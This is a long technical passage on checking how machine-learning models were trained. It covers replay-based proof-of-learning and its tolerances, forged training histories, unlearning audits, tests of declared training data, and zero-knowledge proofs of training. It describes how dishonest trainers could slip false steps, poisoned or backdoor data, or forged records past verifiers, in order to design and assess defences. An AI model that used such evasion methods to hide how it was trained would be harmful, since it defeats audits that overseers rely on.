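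The verifier then picks some of the intervals between saved checkpoints. For each one, the verifier loads the recorded weights $W_t$, repeats the $k$ steps with the recorded batches and settings, and compares the result $W'_{t+k}$ with the recorded $W_{t+k}$. The interval passes if

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta ,$$

where $d$ is a distance, such as the Euclidean one, and $\delta$ is the threshold. Since every replay starts from recorded weights, rounding differences can build up over at most $k$ steps. (With an optimizer such as AdamW, the checkpoints must include its running averages too.)

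Jia and colleagues check the largest updates first. Updates from honest training tend to be small, while a trainer who joined two unrelated runs would leave one very large jump in the record. In their setup, with 390 steps per pass through the data, checking the largest update in each of the 200 passes would find that jump, while checking 200 random steps would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. The rule is much less useful against small false steps. Xia and colleagues' ranking, which also used update size, missed most of the skipped updates.

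Longer intervals between checkpoints reduce storage but make the verifier replay more of the run. If the verifier checks one interval per pass, saving every step would require 78,000 checkpoints but a replay of only 200 steps. Saving every 39 steps would require 2,000 checkpoints and a replay of a tenth of the run. Many trainers already save one checkpoint per pass, but each pass is then a single interval, so the verifier would have to repeat the whole run.

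### Choosing the threshold

The threshold has to be larger than the error of an honest replay, or the verifier will reject honest trainers. It also has to be well below the distance between two independent runs, which start from different weights and use different batches. Jia and colleagues measured honest errors as a fraction of that distance:

| Model and data | Replaying one step | Replaying the whole run | Whole run, deterministic settings |
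|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |

Even with the same initial weights and batches, a replay of the whole run ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated run would, so any threshold on the final weights alone would be of little use. But over one step, the gap between these two distances is wide, and $\delta$ can be set within it.

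But the upper end of that gap is a lenient standard. A replay that lands much closer to the record than an unrelated run doesn't show that the trainer used the declared examples throughout the interval. Suppose a model has a single weight and the last step of an interval uses 100 examples, each with a gradient of 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight should move by 0.2. If the trainer secretly replaces one example with another whose gradient is −2, the average gradient falls to 1.96 and the weight moves by 0.196, so the recorded weight is off by only 0.004.

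Suppose also that an honest replay of the interval is off by at most 0.001 on the trainer's type of GPU, and by 0.005 on another type. The verifier can then choose between two kinds of mistake:

| Case | Distance from the record | $\delta = 0.002$ | $\delta = 0.006$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run, same type of GPU | Up to 0.001 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Honest run, other type of GPU | 0.005 | Rejects | Accepts |
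| False step, same type of GPU | 0.003 to 0.005 | Rejects | Accepts |

No threshold classifies all three cases correctly, because the error from an honest run on the second GPU can be as large as the effect of the false example. A shorter interval between checkpoints would help, since rounding differences would have fewer steps to grow, while the false example would still move the weight by 0.004 too little. However, the trainer would have to store more checkpoints.

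Checking more intervals makes the threshold harder to choose. If an honest interval passes 99% of the time and the errors are independent, an honest trainer passes 100 out of 100 checks only 37% of the time. The verifier then has to loosen the threshold or tolerate some failures.

### Why nobody can prove a threshold right

Researchers have since produced false records that passed checks of this kind. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that includes most of the method's inventors, explained in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* why nobody can yet prove the method secure or insecure.

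Their first argument is about noise. Let $g_t$ be the update at step $t$, which varies a little from machine to machine, and $\bar g_t$ its average. If honest updates should pass with probability $\tau$, the tightest threshold for that step is the smallest $\delta_t$ with

$$\Pr\big[d(g_t,\bar g_t)\le \delta_t\big] \ge \tau .$$

Fang and colleagues proved that a tightest threshold exists for the usual distances. But to calculate it at a given step, the verifier would need to know the distribution of the noise there, which depends on the weights, hyperparameters, chip and software, and no general model of that noise exists. A verifier who uses one fixed $\delta$ for the whole run will therefore be too lenient at some steps, and can't tell by how much.

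They suggest making the threshold proportional to the size of the update, which would be a partial improvement. If the replayed and recorded updates differ by less than a tenth of the shorter one's length, their directions differ by less than six degrees. A fixed threshold does not guarantee this late in training, when the updates themselves may be smaller than $\delta$. But the right proportion again depends on the noise.

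The choice of intervals has a similar gap. Checking a subset of updates would be as good as checking all of them if a false update anywhere always led to a failure within the subset. Nobody knows how to find such a subset, and Fang and colleagues doubt that the largest updates form one, because choosing updates by size ignores how they depend on one another.

The other argument is about whether a trainer could construct a valid record after training. Jia and colleagues conjectured that working backward from finished weights to such a record takes at least as much computation as training. If the loss has a single minimum, many different runs lead to the same weights. Neural networks have many minima, and Fang and colleagues couldn't determine whether knowing one of them reduces the computation needed to find another path to it, which remains an open problem. They recommend relying more on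 cryptographic commitments, particularly to the dataset, so that a trainer can't invent the record afterward. The next section discusses other reasons it matters whether the same weights can have several histories.

### Tying the record to the data

Someone who wants to apply a theorem would need more than a proof of the conjecture. The proof would rule out forgeries that take little computation, but a company that trained on forbidden data has already paid for one training run and may be willing to pay for a second to hide it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a stricter goal, *proof-of-training-data*. The verifier must usually accept a truthful account of the dataset and usually reject a false one, no matter how much computation, within feasible limits, the trainer spent on it.

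They don't claim to have reached this goal. They offer several tests that work on a *transcript* of the data, code, settings and checkpoints, but say the tests are "not provably robust".

One of their measures prevents the trainer from making the random choices. The trainer must compute the seed from the dataset using a public rule, and the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. The trainer can't look at the weights and then write examples to suit them, because any change to the data would change the seed and therefore the whole run.

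This makes the seed unpredictable but doesn't limit the number of attempts. A trainer who dislikes the result can delete a comma from one document and get a new seed. A seed from a public lottery would be safer, as long as the trainer gets only one attempt.

The other new test uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, let

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d .$$

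$M$ is large when the model does better on $d$ than on text it hasn't seen. In experiments with GPT-2 and models of the Pythia family, $M$ was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the example, and then declined. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million.

To check an interval, the verifier computes how much $M$ rose between the checkpoints at its start and end, both for the claimed training examples and for held-out ones. Suppose it uses the 10th percentile of the held-out rises as a threshold. If the trainer skipped a fraction $\lambda$ of the claimed examples, those should behave like held-out ones, so at least $0.1\lambda$ of the claimed examples should fall below the threshold. Therefore $\lambda$ is at most about 40% if 4% of the claimed examples fall below it, and at most about 5% if only 0.5% do.

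The test uses the losses on a small sample of examples and requires no retraining, so the verifier can apply it to every interval and replay only the suspicious ones. Choi and colleagues report that it adds as little as 1.3% to the original training compute. The trainer must trust the verifier with both the data and the weights.

A test for missing examples isn't much help against extra ones, because a model can memorize everything on the declared list and also train on something else. Liu and Sharma (2026) compared methods in *Training Witnesses* and found that the memorization test couldn't reliably detect added data. Choi and colleagues also accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs in only a few examples. A few examples can be enough to create a backdoor, so the test is better suited to checking, for example, whether a trainer used most of the safety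 data it declared.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Three schemes from 2026 deal with the tolerance in different ways. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps it but applies it to differences between gradients. The verifier replays an interval from its recorded start, as before, then computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the replayed weights and one at the recorded weights, and compares them entry by entry.

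A single distance can miss a deviation that affects only a few entries. OVIG therefore compares the differences with a limit at each of 23 percentiles, from the smallest differences to the largest, for absolute and relative differences separately. The interval fails if any percentile exceeds its limit.

To set the limits, someone trains honestly for a short time before the job starts, replays the intervals on a range of GPUs, and records the largest difference at each entry. Su and colleagues used nine NVIDIA GPU models and one from AMD. They multiply the limits by three for actual checks.

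They calibrated the limits on the first 100 steps of several runs and tested them on the next 3,000. Even without the factor of three, the check rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. With the factor, it rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals when they reused limits from one dataset, model setting or GPU on another. The 1.1% rate came from a change of dataset. At that rate, a verifier who checked 25 intervals would reject 24% of honest trainers if rejections were independent. Calibrating on the data the trainer will use would therefore be wise.

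Ordinary shortcuts were easy to detect. When the check covered one step at a time, leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing in lower precision than declared or altering the inputs each produced differences averaging at least 700 times the limit. Su and colleagues also tested a trainer who knows the limits and makes the most harmful change that still passes. This trainer tried to flip 100 selected predictions that had been correct. The table gives the share that flipped when the verifier compared weights by Euclidean distance, as Jia and colleagues did.

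| Steps per interval | Qwen3-4B (language model) | BERT-large (text classifier) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

With OVIG's gradient check, none flipped at any of these lengths. This is good evidence that the defence resists one kind of attack, but the same people designed both.

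Longer intervals require much less storage. In a million-step run that adjusts 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, lengthening each interval from one step to 2,000 reduces the trainer's records from about 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. Checking 5% of the intervals adds 14.3% to the computation, not counting the calibration.

There are then 500 intervals, and the verifier checks 25 of them, so a trainer who falsifies one interval has a 95% chance of escaping detection. To compensate, OVIG requires a deposit, which the trainer loses if any checked interval fails. The deposit may well deter a company that wants to save on computing. It is less reassuring to a user who needs every step to be correct, particularly if planting a backdoor is worth more to the trainer than the deposit. The scheme also assumes that most members of the checking committee are honest, and it does not cover attacks on the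 optimizer's running averages.

### Replaying on the trainer's own machine

Liu and Sharma remove the tolerance from replay by running it on the machine that did the training. A recording program runs alongside the training code. At every step it stores a hash of the batch, a hash of the optimizer state and a *sketch* of the weights, which is a hash of the weights' projections onto a fixed set of random directions. Each entry is signed and linked to the one before.

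Once an entry is fixed, a random number computed from it determines whether the program replays that step, which happens about 1% of the time. The replay uses the same compiled code on the same hardware, so an honestly recorded step should give exactly the same result. This requires training to be deterministic, but results don't have to match across different kinds of GPU. The outside verifier reads through the chain of entries without running any training, then computes the sketch and hash of the finished file to confirm that the record contains them.

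For a model with two billion weights on two GPUs, a step took at most 19% longer with the system, and memory use rose by at most 11%. In tests on a smaller model, the system caught nearly all cases where the trainer had substituted, added or left out enough data for an effective poisoning attack. But Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes many steps false. If a trainer confined the changes to one step, the program would replay that step only 1% of the time. For a change confined to a few weights, the chance of detection they can prove is far lower still.

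The record can also show that a particular text was not in any batch. The simplest guarantee about a finished file is a test on held-out examples, and the record lets the user check that the trainer didn't train on them. The search matches sequences of tokens, so it wouldn't find a paraphrase.

The scheme's security depends on the recording program, which runs on a computer that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. Their fast version instead uses a deliberately obscured program and assumes that the trainer can't copy, change or imitate it. They call this an engineering assumption. It is a much weaker basis for security than the difficulty of finding two files with the same hash, because the trainer can study the program for as long as they like.

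### How loose a tolerance can get

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured what happens when verifiers set the tolerance from their own experience. Their scheme is for scientists who check each other's models. The verifier trains a reference model, and a statistical "judge" compares that model's gradient statistics with those the other scientist reports. The verifier also replays ten random segments of 50 steps each. The error of a segment is the distance between the replayed and recorded end points, divided by the distance the replay moved. An error of 1 means that the recorded end point is as far from the replayed one as the replay moved from its start.

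Each verifier set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in their own honest replays. For a small image classifier, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because the GPU's convolutions gave slightly different results from run to run. In one test, a scientist computed only the first 35 steps of a segment and made up the other 15. The segment passed because its error was 0.58 and that verifier's tolerance was 0.65.

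The replay accounted for nearly all the successful detection. It caught every run in which the scientist had tampered with gradients or mislabelled data throughout. Runs with the last 10% made up passed 31 to 47% of the time, mostly because none of the ten replayed segments fell in that part. No run passed when half of it was made up. The judge couldn't distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones, because the fabricated statistics were copies of real ones with a little noise added. The judge also took the most time, because the verifier has to train a full reference model for it. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, although replaying the ten segments took less than two seconds. The models had at most 500,000 weights.

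Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model. A scientist could therefore submit honest segments from one run with the weights of another. This gap matters more for the origin link than any of the numbers above. Comparing hashes from one segment to the next, and with the submitted file, would close it with little extra computation. OVIG builds this check into its commitment.

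### What a verifier can say about the file

If the trainer can use deterministic kernels and the verifier can rent the same type of GPU, an exact replay is usually the better choice. Deterministic kernels slow the training, but the two parties don't have to agree on an error tolerance. Approximate replay makes sense when the verifier's hardware differs from the trainer's, the trainer can't accept the overhead of software like RepOps, and the main worry is that the trainer skipped some of the work. Skipping work usually changes the weights far more than rounding does. The trainer has to save the checkpoints and commit to them during the run, so a verifier can't use this check on a model whose trainer saved only the final weights.

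Suppose all this is in place and the verifier has replayed every interval successfully. Let $W_i$ be the recorded weights at the start of interval $i$ and $\Phi_i$ the declared training steps in that interval, as the verifier's machine carries them out. With plain gradient descent, the verifier then knows that

$$W_{i+1} = \Phi_i(W_i) + e_i, \qquad \|e_i\| \le \delta .$$

The errors $e_i$ may come from rounding, or the trainer may have chosen them. It doesn't follow that the file is within $\delta$ of what an honest run would have produced. If each interval multiplies the distance between two sets of weights by at most $c$, the distance $D_i$ from an honest run with the same start obeys

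$$D_{i+1} \le c\,D_i + \delta .$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.006$, the distance never exceeds 0.06. With $c = 1.1$, the bound after 100 intervals is about 830, which is too large to be useful. Training a neural network often enlarges small differences, at least early on, so the verifier can't normally assume that $c$ is below 1.

A theorem covers the file if its proof allows for an arbitrary error of size $\delta$ after every interval. Some results about gradient descent with inexact gradients allow for such errors, and the user would have to put the verifier's $\delta$ into the bound. A privacy theorem no longer holds with these errors, because an error well within the tolerance could depend on one person's record. If the verifier replayed only a sample of the intervals, the check doesn't limit $e_i$ in the others.

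## Whether finished weights show how they were trained

All the checks so far need a record of the training run. If the trainer kept none, a verifier might try to infer the training data from the weights. Researchers have studied this mainly for *machine unlearning*, removing the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model, usually because someone has asked a company to delete their data. The company can retrain without those examples, which is expensive, or adjust the existing weights and argue that they are now close to what retraining would have produced.

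*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) objected that closeness can't define unlearning. Suppose that training on a dataset $D$, which contains example $x$, and training on another dataset $D'$, which doesn't, both give the same weights $W$. A test that uses only $W$ gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. "Not trained on $x$" is therefore a property of the training procedure, and nobody can determine it from the weights alone. If closeness were enough, the company could answer a deletion request by doing nothing, because it could have reached its present weights without $x$.

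The usual formal definition of unlearning, which *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) restates, refers to a fixed randomized training algorithm and requires the outputs that this algorithm would produce without the deleted examples. A model can meet this definition and still classify those examples correctly, since a model retrained without them might too.

### Two histories for one file

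Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and the loss $\frac12(w-y)^2$ on an example with label $y$. The gradient is $w-y$, so the average gradient of a batch depends only on the average label. A batch with labels 1 and 11 and a batch with labels 5 and 7 both give $w-6$. With a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, repeated steps on either batch move the weight to 0.6, then to 1.14, and on towards 6. If the trainer used the first batch throughout but recorded the second, the record would fit every saved weight and omit the example labelled 11.

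Thudi and colleagues call the rule that turns one such record into the other a *forging map*. It keeps all the saved weights and replaces the batches $B_t$ with batches $B'_t$ from another dataset, so that every step still passes a replay check:

$$\|W_{t+1} - g(W_t, B'_t)\| \le \epsilon .$$

Here $g$ is one training step and $\epsilon$ is the verifier's tolerance. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which describes a system for zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning, calls forgery exact when $\epsilon = 0$ and approximate when $\epsilon$ is small but positive. Much of the later dispute is about which kind a verifier has to worry about.

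Large batches make approximate forgery easier because averaging hides individual examples. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of one example's gradient and $\mu$ is the mean, the average gradient $\bar g$ of $b$ independent examples satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\|\bar g-\mu\| \ge \epsilon\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 10,000 examples, this is 1%, so the average gradients of two independent batches of that size are within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time. Thudi and colleagues extended the argument to whole runs, proving that for any positive tolerance, a trainer with unlimited fresh data and a free choice of batch size can obtain two datasets that share no examples, one of which forges the other.

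This result describes a limit. The bound for a run is the product of the chances for its steps, so with a chance of 0.98 at each of 1,000 steps, it is $0.98^{1000}$, or about two in a billion. The guarantee therefore means little at ordinary batch sizes. The proof also allows the data to come in any order, although a real recipe usually fixes the order.

Duplicate data is one ordinary cause of exact forgery. If a collection contains two identical copies of a web page, a training record can name either copy and fit the weights equally well, bit for bit.

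The argument rules out a test that works for every file, but it doesn't make every file ambiguous. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses alternative histories to contest *membership inference*, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given example. The researchers found histories they considered valid for at least 98.8% of the training examples in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in CIFAR-10. They could not find such histories for unusual examples, and they proved that finding one can be impossible for linear models. An unusual example can push the weights in a direction that ordinary examples can't reproduce.

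A verifier who sees only a model's answers can tell even less about how it was trained. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) proved that any model has a counterpart with identical outputs whose hidden layer still holds everything the original network had learned, connected to the output by zero weights. They also tried to remove a backdoor from an image classifier when they knew only 10% of the poisoned training images. Editing one layer cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8%. Retraining without the known poisoned images left it at 76 to 100%, because the other poisoned images were still in the data. A test of the outputs would have favoured the edited model, although only the retrained one had never seen the images that were removed. The edited model still held the trigger in its earlier layers, and the backdoor came back after one to ten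 further training steps.

### How much error an alternative history may contain

Thudi and colleagues tested approximate forgery on LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they could replace a batch containing the unwanted example and still reproduce the recorded weights with an error of only about $10^{-6}$. They assumed a verifier has to allow some error, since honest replays don't match exactly either.

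*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) rejects that assumption. It argues that the computation is deterministic given the original seeds, software and hardware, so any error shows that the record is false. It compares an unforgeable training step to a hash without collisions, because no two sets of examples give the same update. The paper gives conditions for unforgeability that a verifier can check quickly at a given checkpoint. Every checkpoint in the experiments met them, including those that the earlier method had classified as forgeable. The small errors also mattered in practice, because they grew into clear differences when training continued.

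Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, thought zero tolerance unrealistic when the verifier doesn't have the original hardware. They proposed comparing an alternative history's error with the error of an honest replay, which earlier work had not measured. They recorded runs of four small models, repeated each step ten times and kept the largest difference. For LeNet with batches of 100 on two NVIDIA GPUs, an RTX 4090 and a V100, the results in 32-bit arithmetic were:

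| Settings | Replay on the same GPU | Replay on the other GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Deterministic | 0 | $10^{-6}$ |

Honest errors were much larger in 16-bit BF16 arithmetic, at up to $7\times10^{-5}$ for LeNet and $6\times10^{-4}$ for a larger image classifier.

Alternative histories usually produced much larger errors than honest training. When they replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit arithmetic and about 100 times in BF16. Replacing a single example was easier, but the error ranged from about ten times the honest error to nearly 100,000 times, and it was largest when the model still had a high loss on the example. This helps the verifier, because an example normally occurs once in every pass through the data, including the early passes when the loss is high. A false record has to get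 through every one of those steps to escape detection.

Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't fool an informed verifier. Their evidence supports this well for 32-bit training, but the margin is small for single examples in BF16, where the errors with batches of 100 were sometimes no larger than those from honest training. Their largest model had 5.7 million weights, so it is unknown how these ratios change at the scale of a language model.

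The verifier must choose a tolerance, as in proof-of-learning. At $10^{-8}$, which suits replays on a single RTX 4090, the verifier would reject an honest trainer who used deterministic settings on a V100. At $10^{-6}$, the verifier would accept errors of the size that Thudi and colleagues reached with larger batches.

### How rare the alternatives are

If a verifier can insist on zero error, a replacement batch works only if it gives exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues point out that the unforgeability proof covers only replacements from the same dataset, and that examples from outside it might work better. They proved that for a fully connected classifier trained with batches of one, two different examples never give the same gradient. For larger batches, infinitely many alternatives can exist if $db > d_1(d+b)$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, $b$ the batch size and $d_1$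 the width of the first hidden layer. This condition can hold only if that layer has fewer units than the batch has examples.

However, these alternatives are batches of arbitrary real numbers, and an image file can store only 256 brightness levels per colour. The researchers know of no efficient method for finding a match among valid images and conjecture that no such method exists.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimated how much of the data space consists of suitable replacements. For linear regression, the share is at most proportional to $\epsilon$, and it falls as fast as $\epsilon^d$ once $\epsilon$ is small compared with the gradient. Their general bound for smooth losses is of order

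$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $r$ counts the directions in which changing the example barely changes the gradient. If $d-r$ is 20, making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of $10^{20}$. If the gradient ignores nearly all of the input, $r$ is close to $d$ and the bound is weak. The same scaling holds for batches.

This doesn't contradict Thudi and colleagues' theorem, which is about what happens as the batch grows at a fixed tolerance. Dixit and colleagues instead keep the batch size fixed and shrink the tolerance.

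The result assumes that the loss has some regularity and that the data are spread out rather than concentrated on a few points. Text consists of discrete tokens, so volume in data space has no direct meaning for it, and exact duplicates violate the assumption that the data are spread out. More importantly, the probabilities describe random draws, while a dishonest trainer would search deliberately. Dixit and colleagues expect such a trainer to need atypical data that statistical tests could detect. This is plausible, but a small volume doesn't by itself prove that all the data inside it are atypical.

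### What a verifier should ask for

Bitwise reproducible training resolves most of the dispute about error, because the verifier can demand an exact match on any supported hardware and a trainer can no longer blame errors in a false record on hardware noise. Srivastava and colleagues argued for removing hardware differences altogether partly because tolerance-based checks are weak.

Rounding can expose a false training history that would match the real one in exact arithmetic. In the example with one weight, suppose the machine keeps three significant digits and training starts at 0.234 instead of 0. Subtracting the weight from the labels 1 and 11 gives 0.766 and 10.8, which add up to 11.6. For the batch with labels 5 and 7, the differences are 4.77 and 6.77, which add up to 11.5. The next weight is 0.814 with the first batch and 0.809 with the second, so an exact replay would reveal the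 substitution. If training starts at 0, however, the two histories agree in every stored digit for the whole run, so a match doesn't prove which one happened.

Whether that matters depends on the claim. If a theorem holds for every run of a procedure, the user only needs to know that some valid run produces the file. So if an exact replay from the initial weights on $D'$ ends at $W$, the theorem covers $W$, even if the trainer first reached it with $D$ and wrote the record afterwards. A property defined in terms of the training data, such as a bound on training error, then holds with respect to $D'$. Claims about probability or about what the trainer actually used require more than the existence of a valid run.

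| Claim about the file | Evidence the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| It is robust at a given input | The file alone |
| Some valid run of the procedure produces it | An exact replay of every step, even from a record written later |
| Its data and seed were drawn as a theorem requires | A commitment to the data and recipe before a public draw of the seed, evidence of how the data were collected, and an exact replay |
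| The declared run didn't use example $x$ | The same commitment and replay, and a search of the committed data |
| It came from a differentially private procedure | Evidence that the procedure added secret random noise, as well as a record of the run |

The order of events in the third row matters because a public draw after the commitment makes a history prepared in advance useless. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) found the same timing problem in protocols for certifying models. Most of the nine earlier works it examined either didn't specify when the trainer learns the audit data or assumed the trainer's data or model was trustworthy.

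Even a committed record covers only one run. Thudi and colleagues warn that an owner could use what it learned from forbidden data to choose permitted data that has the same effect, so a verifier may also need rules about where the data came from.

It can be easier to show that a model did train on something. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that ordinary membership inference can't prove this, because nobody can retrain a large commercial model without the example to measure the test's false positive rate. But a publisher can add a random nine-digit number to an article before releasing it. If the model later assigns that number a higher probability than each of the other 999,999,999, the chance of this without training on it is at most one in a billion. This evidence, too, depends on something the publisher fixed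 before training.

An exact training record lets a model's owner answer a deletion request by producing new weights rather than arguing about the old ones. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) continued training existing language models while recording every batch, seed and step size. To delete examples, the method returns to a checkpoint from before they first appeared and replays the rest of the training with their contribution set to zero. For a model of 2.8 billion weights, the resulting weights and optimizer state matched those of a separately executed comparison run bit for bit.

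The owner has to define "without these examples" in advance, because closing the gaps in the batches gave different weights from leaving them empty. The replay also saves little work when the deleted examples are scattered. Deleting one example at a random position in a single pass means repeating half of the run on average, and deleting 20 means repeating 95% of it. An owner who kept no such record can't replay the training at all, and X's replays don't cover the models' original training, which X had not recorded.

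## Cryptographic proofs of training and attested hardware

The checks described so far all require someone to repeat at least part of the training run with the actual data and weights. A *zero-knowledge proof of training* removes this requirement for the verifier. The trainer publishes commitments to the data and the weights, along with a proof that a stated algorithm produces the committed weights from the committed data. An outsider can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights, in some systems within a fraction of a second.

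### What the proof states

The first practical versions came from Garg and colleagues in 2023 and covered only logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write the statement as three equations:

$$C_W = \mathrm{Com}(W; r), \qquad C_D = \mathrm{Com}(D; \rho), \qquad W = \mathrm{Train}(D).$$

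The algorithm and the two commitments $C_W$ and $C_D$ are public. The weights $W$, the data $D$ and the random numbers $r$ and $\rho$ that hide them stay with the trainer. If training uses a seed, the seed is another input, which the trainer either publishes or commits to.

A proof system for this statement needs three properties:

- **Completeness.** A trainer who followed the algorithm can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts.
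- **Soundness.** A trainer who doesn't know data and weights that satisfy all three equations has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.
- **Zero knowledge.** The verifier learns nothing about the data or weights except that the statement is true.

A sound proof of the whole training run gives a much stronger guarantee than a random audit, because the proof fails if even one step is false.

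### One gradient step as equations

Most proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, so the trainer has to turn the weights and data into integers. Suppose a model predicts $wx$ and its loss is $\frac12(wx-y)^2$, which gives the gradient $x(wx-y)$. Let $w=0.37$, $x=1.25$, $y=1$ and the step size be 0.1. To keep two decimal places, the trainer multiplies each number by 100, which gives 37, 125, 100 and 10. A product of two such integers is 100 times too large, so the program divides it by 100 and rounds down.

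| Operation | Equation to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $37 \times 125 = 100 \times 46 + 25$ | 46 |
| Error | $46 - 100 = -54$ | −54 |
| Gradient | $125 \times (-54) = 100 \times (-68) + 50$ | −68 |
| Size of the update | $10 \times (-68) = 100 \times (-7) + 20$ | −7 |
| New weight | $37 - (-7) = 44$ | 44, or 0.44 |

The trainer supplies all the numbers, and the proof shows that they satisfy the equations. It must also show that every remainder lies between 0 and 99. Otherwise the trainer could claim a prediction of 0.90 by writing $37 \times 125 = 100 \times 90 - 4375$. Melissaris and colleagues warn that, because numbers wrap around when they reach $p$, a dishonest trainer can also make a wrong calculation appear to balance. They report that earlier proofs of training and inference left gaps of this kind, and their protocol checks the range of values throughout.

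Functions such as the exponential don't reduce to a few multiplications, so these systems look up their values in a public table. The verifier in Liang and colleagues' protocol recomputes the table, because a trainer who could choose its entries could substitute a different function.

Matrix products make up most of the work, but a verifier can check that $C = AB$ without recomputing the product, by picking a random vector $v$ and comparing $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$. For matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, this takes about 13 million multiplications instead of 8.6 billion, and a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. Liang and colleagues use a related method called *sumcheck*, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point. Each round halves the sum, so a sum of 2,048 products takes 11 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs one value computed from each matrix,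 and the trainer can prove that value correct against the commitment without revealing the matrix.

To cover a whole run, a system has to link the proofs of the individual steps. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step's proof contains hashes of the states before and after the step, and the protocol folds all the steps into one short proof. The gradients only have to be correct "up to approved approximation bounds", so a theorem about such a run would have to allow for errors within those bounds at every step.

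### Which weights the proof covers

The trainer builds the proof from the numbers computed during the run, and the verifier checks how those numbers relate to one another without having to reproduce the run. If two honest runs of a recipe end in different weights, each can have its own valid proof. Nobody has to set a threshold for rounding differences between machines.

But a proof about a fixed-point run doesn't cover a model trained in floating point, because the two kinds of arithmetic give different results. The step above ended at 0.44, while floating-point arithmetic would have given about 0.4372. If a company trains a model in BF16 on GPUs and then proves a fixed-point run of the same recipe, it has two models, and the proof covers only the second. The company can't assume that both models give the same answers, since Summers and Dinneen's networks gave different answers on more than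 10% of test images after starting one bit apart.

Melissaris and colleagues made a fixed-point version of XGBoost, a widely used program that builds decision trees. Its accuracy was within 1% of the standard version's on every dataset they tried. The similar accuracy is a good reason to publish the fixed-point model, but the proof still doesn't cover the floating-point one. Melissaris and colleagues point out that floating-point training also gives the verifier no unique sequence of values to check against.

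If the trainer reveals $r$, a user who has the file can recompute $C_W$ and so connect the file to the proof. If the weights have to stay secret, later claims about the model need their own proofs. With ZKAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the trainer first proves the training and then answers questions about the data and the weights. ZKAudit hashes the weights inside the proofs, so the trainer can't train one model and answer questions about another.

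Such questions could help with the assumptions link. For example, a user might ask for a proof that no document occurs twice in the committed dataset. But no calculation on the dataset can settle whether the documents are independent draws from some source, because that depends on how someone collected them.

### What the proofs cost

*Kaizen*, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) describe in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, handles ordinary neural networks. After every step, it produces a new commitment and a proof that covers all the training so far. However long the run was, the proof is between one and two megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check. Producing the proof took the first version 22 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier, with batches of 16 images. Liang and colleagues quote a later figure of about 15 minutes (882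 seconds).

At that rate, one pass over 50,000 images would take 32 days. A run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take more than two years even if its steps were as small as Kaizen's, and Open-1B has about 160 times as many weights.

The table gives the costs that Liang and colleagues collected. It also includes VeriLoRA, a system for fine-tuning that Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) discuss in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

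| System | Model | Weights | Time to prove | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | 10 minutes, after 1 hour to commit | The whole run |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 (images) | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes | One step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 (images) | 10.1 million | 15 minutes | One step |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B (language) | 13 billion, of which training changes few | About 4 minutes | One fine-tuning step |
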